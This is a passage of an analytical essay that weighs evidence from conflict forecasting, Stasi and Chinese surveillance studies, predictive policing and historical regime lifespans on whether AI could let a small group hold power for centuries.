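One reason is that there is usually no violence to forecast. The contest divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares about 55 kilometres across, and in an average month fewer than 53 of them had any conflict deaths. A model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate by forecasting zero nearly everywhere. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, report that their entry, which forecast up to a year ahead, consistently beat benchmarks based on past conflict. The differences in score were tiny, but the entry did clearly better in countries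 that had some violence. The February ranking covered only the first months of the contest, which may have put the more complicated models at a disadvantage.

Mittermaier and colleagues say that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start there. Poverty and geography hardly change from month to month, so forecasters can't use them to predict the month when violence will start. A ruler could use such a system to decide where to base troops, but not when to put them on alert.

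### Reading the news with AI

Forecasts can also draw on news, which changes every day. Croicu and von der Maase trained language models on newswire reports about 25 pairs of opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, to forecast whether the fighting would escalate. Their better models scored almost twice as well as a benchmark based on the past year when forecasting one month ahead, but barely better at six months.

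Even the one-month result is modest. Fighting escalated in 51% of the test cases, so a random ranking would score about 0.51 at identifying them, and one of the better models scored 0.60. The test also covered only the most heavily reported conflicts in the world, not first outbreaks in peaceful countries. A much larger language model did worse than the benchmark, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

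Language models can also produce the event data that forecasts depend on. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked several models to label descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon as battles, protests, attacks on civilians or one of three other types. Four small general-purpose models labeled 62 to 79% of the events correctly, while two models specially trained on African conflicts labeled 94 to 97% correctly.

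The errors were systematic. One general-purpose model labelled up to 18% of battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding a phrase that made one side sound illegitimate changed as many as two thirds of the general-purpose models' labels in Cameroon. Special training almost eliminated this sensitivity to wording, but not the bias based on who was fighting. In Nigeria, actions by state forces were labelled as legitimate fighting 36.5% more often than similar actions by other armed groups. Muki and Owolabi concluded that the models weren't ready to work without supervision. Today's largest models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a ruler who relied on a monitor with this bias might not notice that the army was provoking people, which was the most important warning sign in Bangladesh.

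### Once an uprising has begun

In July 2024, Bangladeshi students were protesting against quotas for government jobs. Six protesters died on 16 July, including the student Abu Sayeed, whom police shot on camera. Protests spread to all eight divisions of the country, and Sheikh Hasina, prime minister for fifteen years, fled on 5 August.

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (Siddiqui and Roy, 2025) describes a model that used the previous two days' events to forecast the number of protests across the country. It explained about 65% of the variation, so its typical error was about 40% smaller than that from always guessing the average. The best predictor by far was recent use of excessive force against protesters.

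A government forecaster could not have matched this result at the time. Siddiqui and Roy trained the model only on days before the one it forecast, but they designed it after the uprising was over. They adjusted the choice of predictors to improve the score, and one predictor marked the days that had turned out to be historically important. The model also needed data from the uprising, so it could not have predicted in May that an uprising would happen.

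The study's finding about force may matter more to a ruler than its forecasts. Before 16 July, deaths in a division had no clear effect on the number of protests there the next day, but after that date more deaths led to more protests. A model trained on earlier crackdowns could not have predicted this change. Detect-and-respond control fails badly in this situation, because the government's usual violent response leads to more protest.

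### What forecasters had predicted before two governments fell

Teams in the ViEWS contest submitted forecasts for a period in which two governments fell. They did so six weeks before Hasina fled, and more than five months before rebels took Damascus and ended Bashar al-Assad's rule in Syria on 8 December 2024. The latest data the teams had were from April, before the court ruling that set off the protests in Bangladesh.

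But contestants predicted how many people would die in armed conflicts involving a state, not whether a government would fall. That count generally excludes unarmed protesters shot by police, because the police aren't fighting an armed opponent. So a perfect forecast could have shown few deaths in Bangladesh in the weeks when Hasina lost power.

Syria had been at war since 2011, so any model based on past fighting would have predicted more deaths there, but that is very different from predicting that the government would collapse within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive. Many of Assad's soldiers gave up without much of a fight, and when an army stops fighting, predicted deaths may even fall as the government gets closer to collapse. These forecasts therefore can't show whether a model designed to predict the fall of governments would have given a warning in either country.

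An earlier warning might not have saved Hasina. During its last three weeks, her government could see protests all over the country. It shut down the mobile internet, imposed a curfew and ordered police to shoot people who broke it, but these measures didn't keep her in power.

### What a government's own data would add

All these models rely on public data, which can be a poor guide to political violence. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) linked related events in Africa into 5,659 chains of conflict and sorted them into types using 22 indicators, including income, rainfall, roads and ethnic groups. Knowing a conflict's type did not help predict how big it would become, and sometimes made predictions worse.

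A government can know things that newspapers don't print, such as which colonel has just missed a promotion and which garrison hasn't received its pay. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may come from missing data about important people's motives. A government could also act sooner, because a ruler's AI could read police reports within minutes, while researchers who compile conflict records by hand publish them weeks after the events.

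The main difficulty is that private data add detail but don't provide more examples of revolts to learn from. Goldstone and colleagues had only 117 usable onsets from the whole world over almost half a century. A government that has not faced a coup for thirty years may have millions of records about its officers, but none from just before a coup. It could learn from coups abroad, but it would not have similar records for those countries. Mueller and Rauh cite a study of two countries in which even unusually rich local data predicted new outbreaks poorly. Private data would be more useful for catching officers who had already begun to plot.

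### Scoring a warning that someone acted on

Researchers who forecast a war usually can't stop it, so the outcome is a fair test of their forecast. It is a less fair test when a ruler receives the forecast, because the ruler will try to prevent the war.

Suppose an adviser gives each of fifteen garrisons a 60% chance of mutiny, and nine would mutiny if the rulers did nothing. The rulers raise the soldiers' pay at all fifteen and prevent six of those mutinies, so only three garrisons (20%) mutiny. The adviser's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.32, when it would have been 0.24 without the raise. A rival who gave each garrison a 20% chance would have scored 0.16. The rulers might well dismiss the adviser, even though the warnings helped them prevent six mutinies.

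Retraining an AI system on these results would wrongly teach it that garrisons of this kind are fairly safe, and it would stop warning about them. The rulers would then stop paying extra, and the mutinies would return. Engineers could record each pay rise and correct for it, but they would need to know how many mutinies it prevents.

A lottery like the one for inspections would help to show this, but leaving five of the fifteen garrisons alone would allow about three mutinies. Few rulers would take that risk with the regiment that guards the palace. They could instead have investigators search every flagged garrison for evidence of a plot, and count how often the searches found some. But investigators who know that their superiors expect a plot have a reason to invent one, as Stalin's secret police did.

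## Studies of surveillance in use

Governments have monitored whole populations for decades, so researchers can study its effects without waiting for AGI. The fullest records come from East Germany, where protesters occupied the secret police's offices in late 1989 before officers could destroy all the files.

### The Stasi and its informers

By 1988 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that took over its files. That was about one informer for every hundred East Germans (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008). Most informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported to a Stasi officer on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their own spouses. Not all of them spied; about 18% provided logistical support and 19% were loyal officials (Steinert, *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance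 on Political Imprisonment*, 2022).

Even this workforce could examine only a sample of what people wrote. In Erfurt, the Stasi opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted on an average day (Popplewell 1992, *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*), whereas an AI system could read all of them.

The Stasi knew who its organised opponents were. Its *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (1989), translated by German History in Documents and Images, counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 members, nearly all sheltered by Protestant churches. About 600 people led the groups, and about 60 formed what it called the "hard core". The Stasi therefore had roughly 75 informers for every member of the opposition and 3,000 for every member of the hard core. But it couldn't eliminate the groups, because a new one formed for each one that broke up. The report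 is dated 1 June 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened five months later.

### The people who weren't on the list

The figure of 2,500 excluded sympathisers, whom the Stasi considered politically misled. In Granovetter's terms, the Stasi had listed the people with the lowest thresholds and ignored nearly everyone who might follow them.

Pfaff (2001) argues in *Limits of Coercive Surveillance* that East Germans adapted to surveillance by conforming in public and withdrawing into a private life that the Stasi never fully penetrated. A regime like this can count on obedience while its power looks too strong to challenge, but may face a sudden revolt once its authority is in doubt. This fits Kuran's account of preference falsification.

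The Stasi collected some accurate information about the wider public, but much of it was lost before it reached headquarters. A former officer in the central analysis department, quoted by Popplewell, recalled that local offices compiled the reports and regional offices condensed them again, so headquarters no longer received the original information. Another problem was that the Stasi shared the Communist Party's ideology. The June report blames the opposition largely on Western governments, diplomats and journalists. Popplewell concludes that the Stasi gave the Party a distorted picture of society, which encouraged it to resist reform.

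In late August the minister for state security, Erich Mielke, called in his regional chiefs to describe the mood in their districts. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, he kept interrupting them, then talked for as long as all of them combined. He also asked one general whether 17 June, the date of the 1953 uprising, was about to break out tomorrow. An edition of the Stasi's secret reports from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, notes that on 11 September the Stasi reported that members of the ruling party hardly differed any more from non-members. Within weeks the opposition had become a mass movement.

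An earlier warning might not have saved the East German regime. Walter Süß, in the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, describes a bargain in which East Germans obeyed in return for rising living standards. By the 1980s the state could no longer keep its side. To earn a million West German marks from exports, its industry spent 2.5 million East German marks in 1981 and 4.2 million in 1988. Süß thinks the Stasi had no hope of containing the political effects while the causes remained, and that many of its officers knew this. The Soviet Union, whose troops had crushed the 1953 uprising, had economic troubles of its own and did not step in.

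AI could have solved some of these problems. If a system had read every original report, officers would not have had to condense the reports repeatedly for headquarters, although the system might have had the same ideological bias as the officers who trained it. A ruler with loyal robot soldiers would not have needed Soviet troops. East Germany's collapse is therefore weak evidence about the dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. It is stronger evidence against lasting control by a group that knows its opponents well but still depends on foreign allies, imported goods and human soldiers.

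### What informers did to trust and income

Simply comparing places with many and few informers could be a misleading way to judge whether the Stasi's spying harmed the society it was meant to protect, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, got round this by comparing neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. The central government made almost every decision, but each district's Stasi office chose its own methods. Neighbouring counties therefore had the same laws and often a similar history, yet could have very different numbers of informers. Across the country, the share of residents who actively spied ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% by county. The economists also predicted each county's share from the average in the rest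 of its district, to remove purely local reasons for recruiting more informers. They used a long-running survey to follow people according to where they had lived before the Wall fell, even if those people later moved.

In a typical county of 50,000 people, about 190 were active spies. Seventy more spies, an increase of one standard deviation, lowered residents' trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone of average trust from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The same increase also cut residents' monthly income by 84 euros, raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, and made them less likely to take part in politics. If 25,000 residents of that county later earned wages, together they would lose about 25 million euros a year, or 360,000 euros for each additional spy.

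A ruler might accept lower trust and incomes, since people who don't trust strangers are harder to recruit into a conspiracy and some dictators can tolerate a poorer country. But Lichter and colleagues measured attitudes and incomes after 1990, so their results can't show whether informers prevented protests while the regime lasted. It's also unclear whether AI surveillance would do the same damage. Cameras don't require people to betray their friends, as informing does, but people who think they are being monitored through their phones may still confide in each other less.

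### Whether more information means more arrests

A German parliamentary commission of inquiry estimated that East Germany imprisoned between 200,000 and 250,000 people for political reasons. Steinert argued that better surveillance can raise or lower such numbers, depending on the ruler. If a ruler is determined to catch every opponent and locks up people who only might be opponents, better information reduces arrests by clearing some of the innocent. It increases arrests under a ruler who imprisons only confirmed opponents, because more of them are identified.

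Steinert put East Germany in the first group and tested this on county records from the 1980s. The Stasi opened a preliminary file on anyone whose loyalty it doubted. Counties with more informers per file had fewer political imprisonments the following year. The Stasi also relied more on what it called "decomposition" in counties where informers made up more of the population. Its agents spread rumours about dissidents, wrecked their careers, sent their spouses anonymous love letters, and broke into their homes to remove objects and make them feel they were losing control.

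Informer numbers hardly changed within a county, and 98% of their variation was between counties. Steinert therefore had to compare different counties, which weakens the comparison because they may also have differed in ways that the available statistics don't capture.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found the opposite in China. It compares counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers have to keep everyone content when they can't tell who is hostile, but that surveillance lets them arrest the dangerous few and spend less on everyone else. Steinert's theory allows for both results if Chinese officials were the thriftier kind of ruler. Either way, the number of arrests is a poor measure of how tightly a country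 is controlled.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI surveillance comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also called *AI-tocracy*. They searched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and matched these with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. One police contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

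When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They bought only slightly more than usual just before the unrest, so they seem to have reacted to it rather than anticipated it.

That makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. If places with more unrest buy more AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. The four economists used the weather to address this problem. Certain combinations of thunder, rain and visibility make local unrest more likely on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China, and the police cannot control the weather. If AI helps the police, the same weather should lead to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI.

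| What the prefecture had bought earlier | Effect of the weather on unrest, with average purchases | Effect with purchases one standard deviation higher | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Facial recognition and cameras together | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5%, possibly chance |

The last row is evidence against another explanation, that well-run prefectures might both buy new technology and have less unrest. If that explained the result, facial recognition in hospitals and schools should also have appeared to reduce unrest, and it didn't. But the 25% estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

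The study also covers fairly minor trouble. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, for example of a boycott. None came close to bringing down the government. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Their other main finding is relevant to MacAskill's idea of a hazard that keeps falling. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts that followed unrest thus helped to pay for better AI, which could make later unrest easier to suppress. Seven years of data can't show how long such a cycle would continue or where it would level off.

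### The platform in Xinjiang

Chinese police have used surveillance most extensively in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officers there used to send data to a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app flagged 36 types of people for attention. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, and carrying a phone registered to somebody else. The platform then sent officers to investigate, and they entered their findings in the app.

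According to Chinese government documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

Nobody outside the government can say how many of these people had planned to do anything. Interning almost two thirds of them also prevented anyone from finding out whether the platform was right about them. As a method of control, this was closer to Stalin's quotas than to accurate prediction. The authorities had also surrounded people with checkpoints and police stations, so the calm that followed can't be credited to the software.

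### The protests of November 2022

China's largest protests in decades also began in Xinjiang. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi, the regional capital, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had kept the victims from escaping. Crowds gathered in Ürümqi the next day and in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the weekend. Some people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

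The cameras did not prevent any of this. There was no organisation to infiltrate, and the fire was an accident. Millions of people already shared the same grievance and saw the same videos within hours.

The police were much better at finding people afterwards. *The New York Times* described a man in Beijing who wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest and changed his jacket on the way home to avoid being followed. The police called him the next day because his phone had been in the area, and twenty minutes later they were at his door. Elsewhere, officers stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps. The protests soon faded.

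On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. People lost their main grievance just as protesting became more dangerous, so it's difficult to separate the effect of lifting the restrictions from the effect of the policing. East Germany's leaders, who were short of money, had much less to offer.

### Do regimes that spy more last longer?

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright compared dictatorships around the world in *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Of 91 that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. They also found, as Steinert notes, that dictatorships which increase digital repression tend to become more violent, so the technology seems to add to older methods more than it replaces them.

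However, the survivors may have lasted for other reasons, since secure and wealthy regimes can afford more technology. Suppose there are 100 dictatorships. Fifty are rich, with a 2% chance of collapse each year, and fifty are poor, with a 6% chance. Forty of the rich ones and ten of the poor ones buy surveillance systems, which have no effect on their chance of collapse. The buyers would collapse at an average rate of 2.8% a year, compared with 5.2% for the others, so a researcher comparing the two groups could easily conclude that surveillance nearly halves the risk.

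The bias can also make surveillance look less useful than it is, if threatened governments buy more of it, as Chinese prefectures did with facial recognition after unrest. To separate these effects, researchers would need a natural experiment like those based on the weather in China or district borders in East Germany, but nobody has found one for whole countries.

### Predicting crime in democracies

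Police in democracies have tried to predict crime, and outsiders have been able to check the results. In 2013 the Chicago police listed the 426 people they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence and referred them to local commanders. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have been inaccurate, or the commanders may not have known how to help the people on it. Officers may have turned to the list when they needed a suspect, which could explain the arrests.

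Other systems predict where crime will happen. In a trial in Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) alternated at random between patrol maps drawn by an algorithm and maps drawn by police analysts. Some of the researchers had founded a company to sell the method. The algorithm correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and patrols that followed its maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%.

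The Markup, a news organisation, later obtained 23,631 predictions that the same company had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each named a small area and a type of crime. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a hit rate below 0.5%. Deterrence is unlikely to explain the low rate, since a police captain said the department had hardly used the software.

Both results can be true. If an average block has a 0.2% chance of a burglary during a shift, an algorithm that finds blocks with twice the risk is a real improvement, but 99.6% of its alerts will still be wrong. Police patrol anyway, so they lose nothing by following these alerts. A wrong alert does more harm when it sends a battalion to the wrong garrison.

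### Language models as watchers

Older surveillance systems could match a face or a forbidden word, but people had to work out what a conversation meant. Language models can do much of that work. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request shows what officials wanted, but not that anyone built the system or that it worked. No published study yet measures the effect of language models on unrest as the *AI-tocracy* study did for facial recognition.

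AI companies set some limits on the use of their models for surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States. Such rules can restrain a government that depends on the company's models, but not one that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. They offer no protection if the small group seeking control is the company's own leadership.

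### Prediction, deterrence or quick response

Prediction has the weakest record in these cases. The Stasi didn't foresee the crowds of 1989, Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest had begun, and nobody has shown that the platform in Xinjiang could pick out dangerous people.

Deterrence is harder to judge, because nobody can count the protests that fear prevents. In China, Beraja and colleagues found that cameras without facial recognition did not reduce later unrest. People can see a camera but not its software, so if the sight of cameras scared them into staying home, cameras alone should have had some effect. Perhaps people were deterred only once they learned that the police could identify them, in which case deterrence depends on a reputation for quick response. East Germans feared the Stasi, but only as long as they believed the state would punish them.

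The studies give the most direct support to the use of surveillance for quick response. In 2022, police identified protesters within a day, although the government also gave up the policy that had set off the protests. This evidence favors a ruler who relies on detecting threats and responding to them, but only when the threats leave time for a response. None of these studies covers an attempt by armed insiders to seize power in one night.

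The gains are also modest when the aim is to rule for centuries. If cutting unrest by a quarter also cut a regime's yearly risk of collapse by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, its chance of lasting a century would rise from 37% to 47%. The real effect on collapse is probably smaller, since most protests don't threaten a government.

China has used facial recognition widely for about twelve years without a change of regime. A regime with a 22% chance of collapse each year would survive that long one time in twenty, so the record rules out very little. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a yearly chance of collapse below about 0.07%. To show with 95% confidence that regimes using facial recognition widely are that stable, researchers would need to observe about 4,300 years of rule without a collapse. A hundred such regimes would provide that in 43 years, but only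 if the technology and the methods of resisting it stayed the same throughout.

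## How long regimes and institutions have lasted

Historians and political scientists have dated the rise and fall of hundreds of regimes, though none of these had facial recognition. We can use those dates to estimate a regime's yearly risk of ending, and compare it with the risk of about 0.07% that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

### Modern dictatorships

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz list the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders can come from, so a regime can outlast its leader. When extremists killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, another officer from his inner circle took over and the regime continued. Iran has had two autocratic regimes since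 1925, because clerics overthrew the Shah's monarchy in 1979 and set up their own regime.

This definition suits the question about the twelve rulers because it tracks whether the same group keeps control. The median regime lasted 14 years, which corresponds to a 4.8% chance of ending each year if the risk is constant. The median was eight years for military regimes, where officers govern together and restrain one another, and for personalist regimes, where one person controls policy and appointments. Monarchies lasted longest, with about a 2% risk of ending each year, compared with 13% for military regimes.

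Dictatorship often continues after a particular group of dictators loses power. By one common measure, the median unbroken period of autocracy was 28 years, twice the median for a single autocratic regime, because a new autocracy replaced more than half of the regimes that fell. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022), which models how countries move between types of government, estimates that full autocracies last about 84 years on average and full democracies about 337.

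Force, including coups, uprisings, rebellions and foreign invasions, ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes that fell. Military regimes more often ended through an election or a rule change that insiders had agreed to. One reason may be what happens to leaders afterwards. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders who lost power were exiled, jailed or killed, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

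Insiders have overthrown more dictators than crowds have, but the gap has narrowed. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, the share of departing autocrats who fell to revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, while coups became much less common.

### Empires and early states

Empires have lasted far longer. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant risk of ending. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210. A constant risk again fitted the data well, although a good fit doesn't prove that the risk was constant.

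The last column of the table shows the share of each group's yearly risk that AI would have to remove for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

| | Yearly risk of ending | Survives 100 years | Share of risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes since 1946 | 13% | practically nil | 99.5% |
| All autocratic regimes since 1946 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 98.6% |
| Monarchies since 1946 | 2% | 13% | 97% |
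| Arbesman's empires | 0.45% | 63% | 85% |
| Ciliberti's empires | 0.34% | 71% | 79% |

AI therefore has to remove about four fifths of the danger if the twelve rulers are like a typical empire, and nearly all of it if they are like a typical modern dictatorship.

The modern figures are the better guide to whether a small group can keep control, because an empire can go through many coups and still count as the same empire. In Ciliberti's data, each Chinese dynasty is a separate political entity, but the Roman Empire is a single one, however many generals seized the throne. Individual rulers were much less secure than empires. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that half of all Chinese emperors' reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended within ten years, which means a risk of about 6.7% a year.

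### Whether survival makes a regime safer

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that among hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. If the risk were constant instead, a state that had lasted 500 years would be as likely to end in the next year as one that had just formed. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts the levelling off with human ageing, in which the risk of death doubles every six or seven years and never levels off.

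Possible reasons for the rise include damage to the environment, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Older societies may also recover more slowly from shocks. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes how the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States suffered crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time.

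Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Scheffer and colleagues used two databases, of 324 and 291 states, and counted anything from a new ruling elite to a complete collapse as the end of a state. End dates can also be doubtful. The Byzantine Empire's could be 1204, when Constantinople fell to Crusaders, or 1453, when it fell to the Turks. States that lasted only a few years are also less likely to appear in the records, which would make young states look safer than they were.

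Which pattern holds matters a great deal to a group that wants to rule for centuries. In this example, the three patterns give fairly similar chances of lasting 200 years but very different chances of lasting a thousand.

| Yearly risk | Survives 50 years | Survives 200 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for fifty years, then halves every fifty years | 61% | 39% | 37% |
| Always 0.34% | 84% | 51% | 3% |
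| Rises from 0.1% to 0.7% over 200 years, then stays there | 92% | 45% | 0.2% |

The regime in the table that is most likely to survive its first fifty years is also the least likely to last a thousand. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires the falling pattern in the first row, which neither study of empires and states found.

Modern data provide some evidence that the risk of a regime ending falls as it ages. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) measures how long countries keep roughly the same institutions, and finds that many change quickly while a few stay the same for unusually long periods. We would see this pattern if regimes became safer with age, but also if some were sturdy from the start and outlasted the fragile ones, without any becoming safer. In *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments, the risk in many countries was high for new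 governments, then fell, and rose again for old ones.

Ciliberti's results also suggest that changes in an empire's size may give rulers little warning of collapse. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires shrank somewhat during the last fifth of their lives, but were usually still about their historical average size when they ended.

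### When the leader dies

Sandberg estimates that dictators would rule only four years longer on average if nobody aged. This is compatible with Caplan's claim that succession drove ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, because Caplan's claim is about what happens to a regime's goals after a ruler leaves office, not how long the ruler stays.

Most dictators lose power before old age matters. In one dataset that Geddes and colleagues used, autocratic leaders ruled for an average of about seven years before they were ousted. A dictator who never aged but had a one in seven chance of losing power each year would have only a 1% chance of ruling for thirty years. The Chinese emperors fit this pattern, since their long reigns didn't end at a higher rate than short ones. If ageing had been the main threat, long reigns should have ended at a higher rate, because people are more likely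 to die as they get older.

However, longer lives would help entrenched dictators more than others, and they are the ones most likely to try for permanent rule. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that personalist leaders who have ruled for twenty years are most likely to leave office by dying. If the average gain of four years went entirely to one dictator in ten, each of them would rule for forty years longer.

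A leader's death rarely brings down the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz concluded in *When Dictators Die* that death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not create an opportunity for regime change. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), they studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and in 87% of cases the regime was still intact at the end of the following year. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% when leaders left in other ways.

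If a regime changes leaders every thirty years and has an 87% chance of surviving each succession, its chance of surviving all 33 successions in a thousand years is about 1%. This estimate is somewhat too low, because some of the regimes that fell after a leader's death would have fallen in the same year even if the leader had lived. But it may be too high for a group dominated by one person. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, found that a regime crisis is especially likely after the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in their own hands.

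A regime's policies may change even when the regime survives. In *Do Leaders Matter*, Jones and Olken (2003) compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office. The timing of these deaths was largely random, so changes in growth are unlikely to have caused them. Growth rates shifted after the deaths, particularly in autocracies, where growth tended to improve substantially. This supports Caplan's view that a new leader can take a country in a different direction while the same party stays in power. Stalin's and Mao's deaths both led to great changes in how their parties ruled, though neither death ended a regime by Geddes and colleagues' definition.

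Succession does not always change a regime so much. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. 80,000 Hours cites its rule as one of the longest under totalitarianism. Keeping power in a family with much to lose from reform may have worked better than relying on committed officials, but two successions are too few to show that it would work for centuries.

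### Institutions that lasted a thousand years

The five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data all lasted more than a thousand years. They are Elam in Iran, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, the Roman and Byzantine empires, and the Republic of Venice. Chance may be enough to explain most of their longevity. With 168 empires and a constant 0.34% risk of ending each year, we would expect about six to reach a thousand years even if all were equally well designed.

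Elam and the Pandyan dynasty are harder to explain this way, since each lasted about 2,000 years. The same calculation gives only a 2% chance that two or more empires would last that long. They may have been sturdier than the others, or historians may have given a single name to several successive states.

Venice is the most relevant example of rule by a small group, because a few noble families ran it for centuries. The nobles elected their head of state, the doge, for life through a long series of votes and lotteries, which made it hard for any one family to fix the result. They largely closed membership to new families from 1297, but later sold it to rich families when they needed money for wars. The republic and its ruling class survived until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797, though its territory and trade changed greatly. Sharing power probably helped the nobles, since no single death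 or ambitious doge could easily end their rule, but it did not protect them from a much stronger army.

The Catholic Church is older still. Popes usually take office late in life and rule fairly briefly, so the Church has survived hundreds of successions. It kept many of its central beliefs, but it lost its territory in central Italy in 1870, and in the 1960s it allowed priests to say Mass in local languages instead of Latin. It could give up its army and most of its land because its members mainly obey by choice. Rulers who depend on force can't do the same and stay in control.

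The United States Constitution has lasted partly because people can amend it. The original text protected slavery, which an 1865 amendment abolished. A slaveholder in 1790 who wanted the Constitution to preserve his way of life would have considered this outcome a failure.

These cases suggest that flexibility helps an organisation survive but makes it less likely to keep its original goals. Tim Lenton, who worked on the study by Scheffer and colleagues, said that societies that came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process". A small group that mainly wants to stay in charge can adopt new policies whenever the old ones become dangerous, while one that wants its ideology to last has fewer ways to adapt.

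### Which causes of collapse AI might remove

Conquest used to be a very common way for states to end, and it would be the easiest to prevent if the group had unchallenged military superiority. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states across Europe, Asia and Africa. Internal crises ended 30% of the simulated states, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. But the largest empires, which had few rivals strong enough to invade them, all collapsed from within. In the model, these crises happen when the elite has more members than there are positions for them. A world government might therefore avoid conquest but still face such a crisis, unless AI made elites unnecessary.

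Rivals can also undermine a regime without conquering it. Forethought gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed because it feared conflict with well-equipped foreigners. The twelve rulers could also suppress dangerous technology, but only as long as nobody abroad developed it.

Loyal AI soldiers would remove the threat of a military coup, and monitoring could help against uprisings, but regimes also end without force. The average dictatorship has a 4.8% risk of ending each year. If the twelve faced the same risk, force accounted for 80% of it (roughly the share among personalist regimes), and AI eliminated all of that, the remaining risk would be about 1% a year. They would then have a 38% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The benefit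 could be larger, since rulers often agree to elections because they fear a coup or revolt, and rulers with a loyal robot army would have less reason to negotiate.

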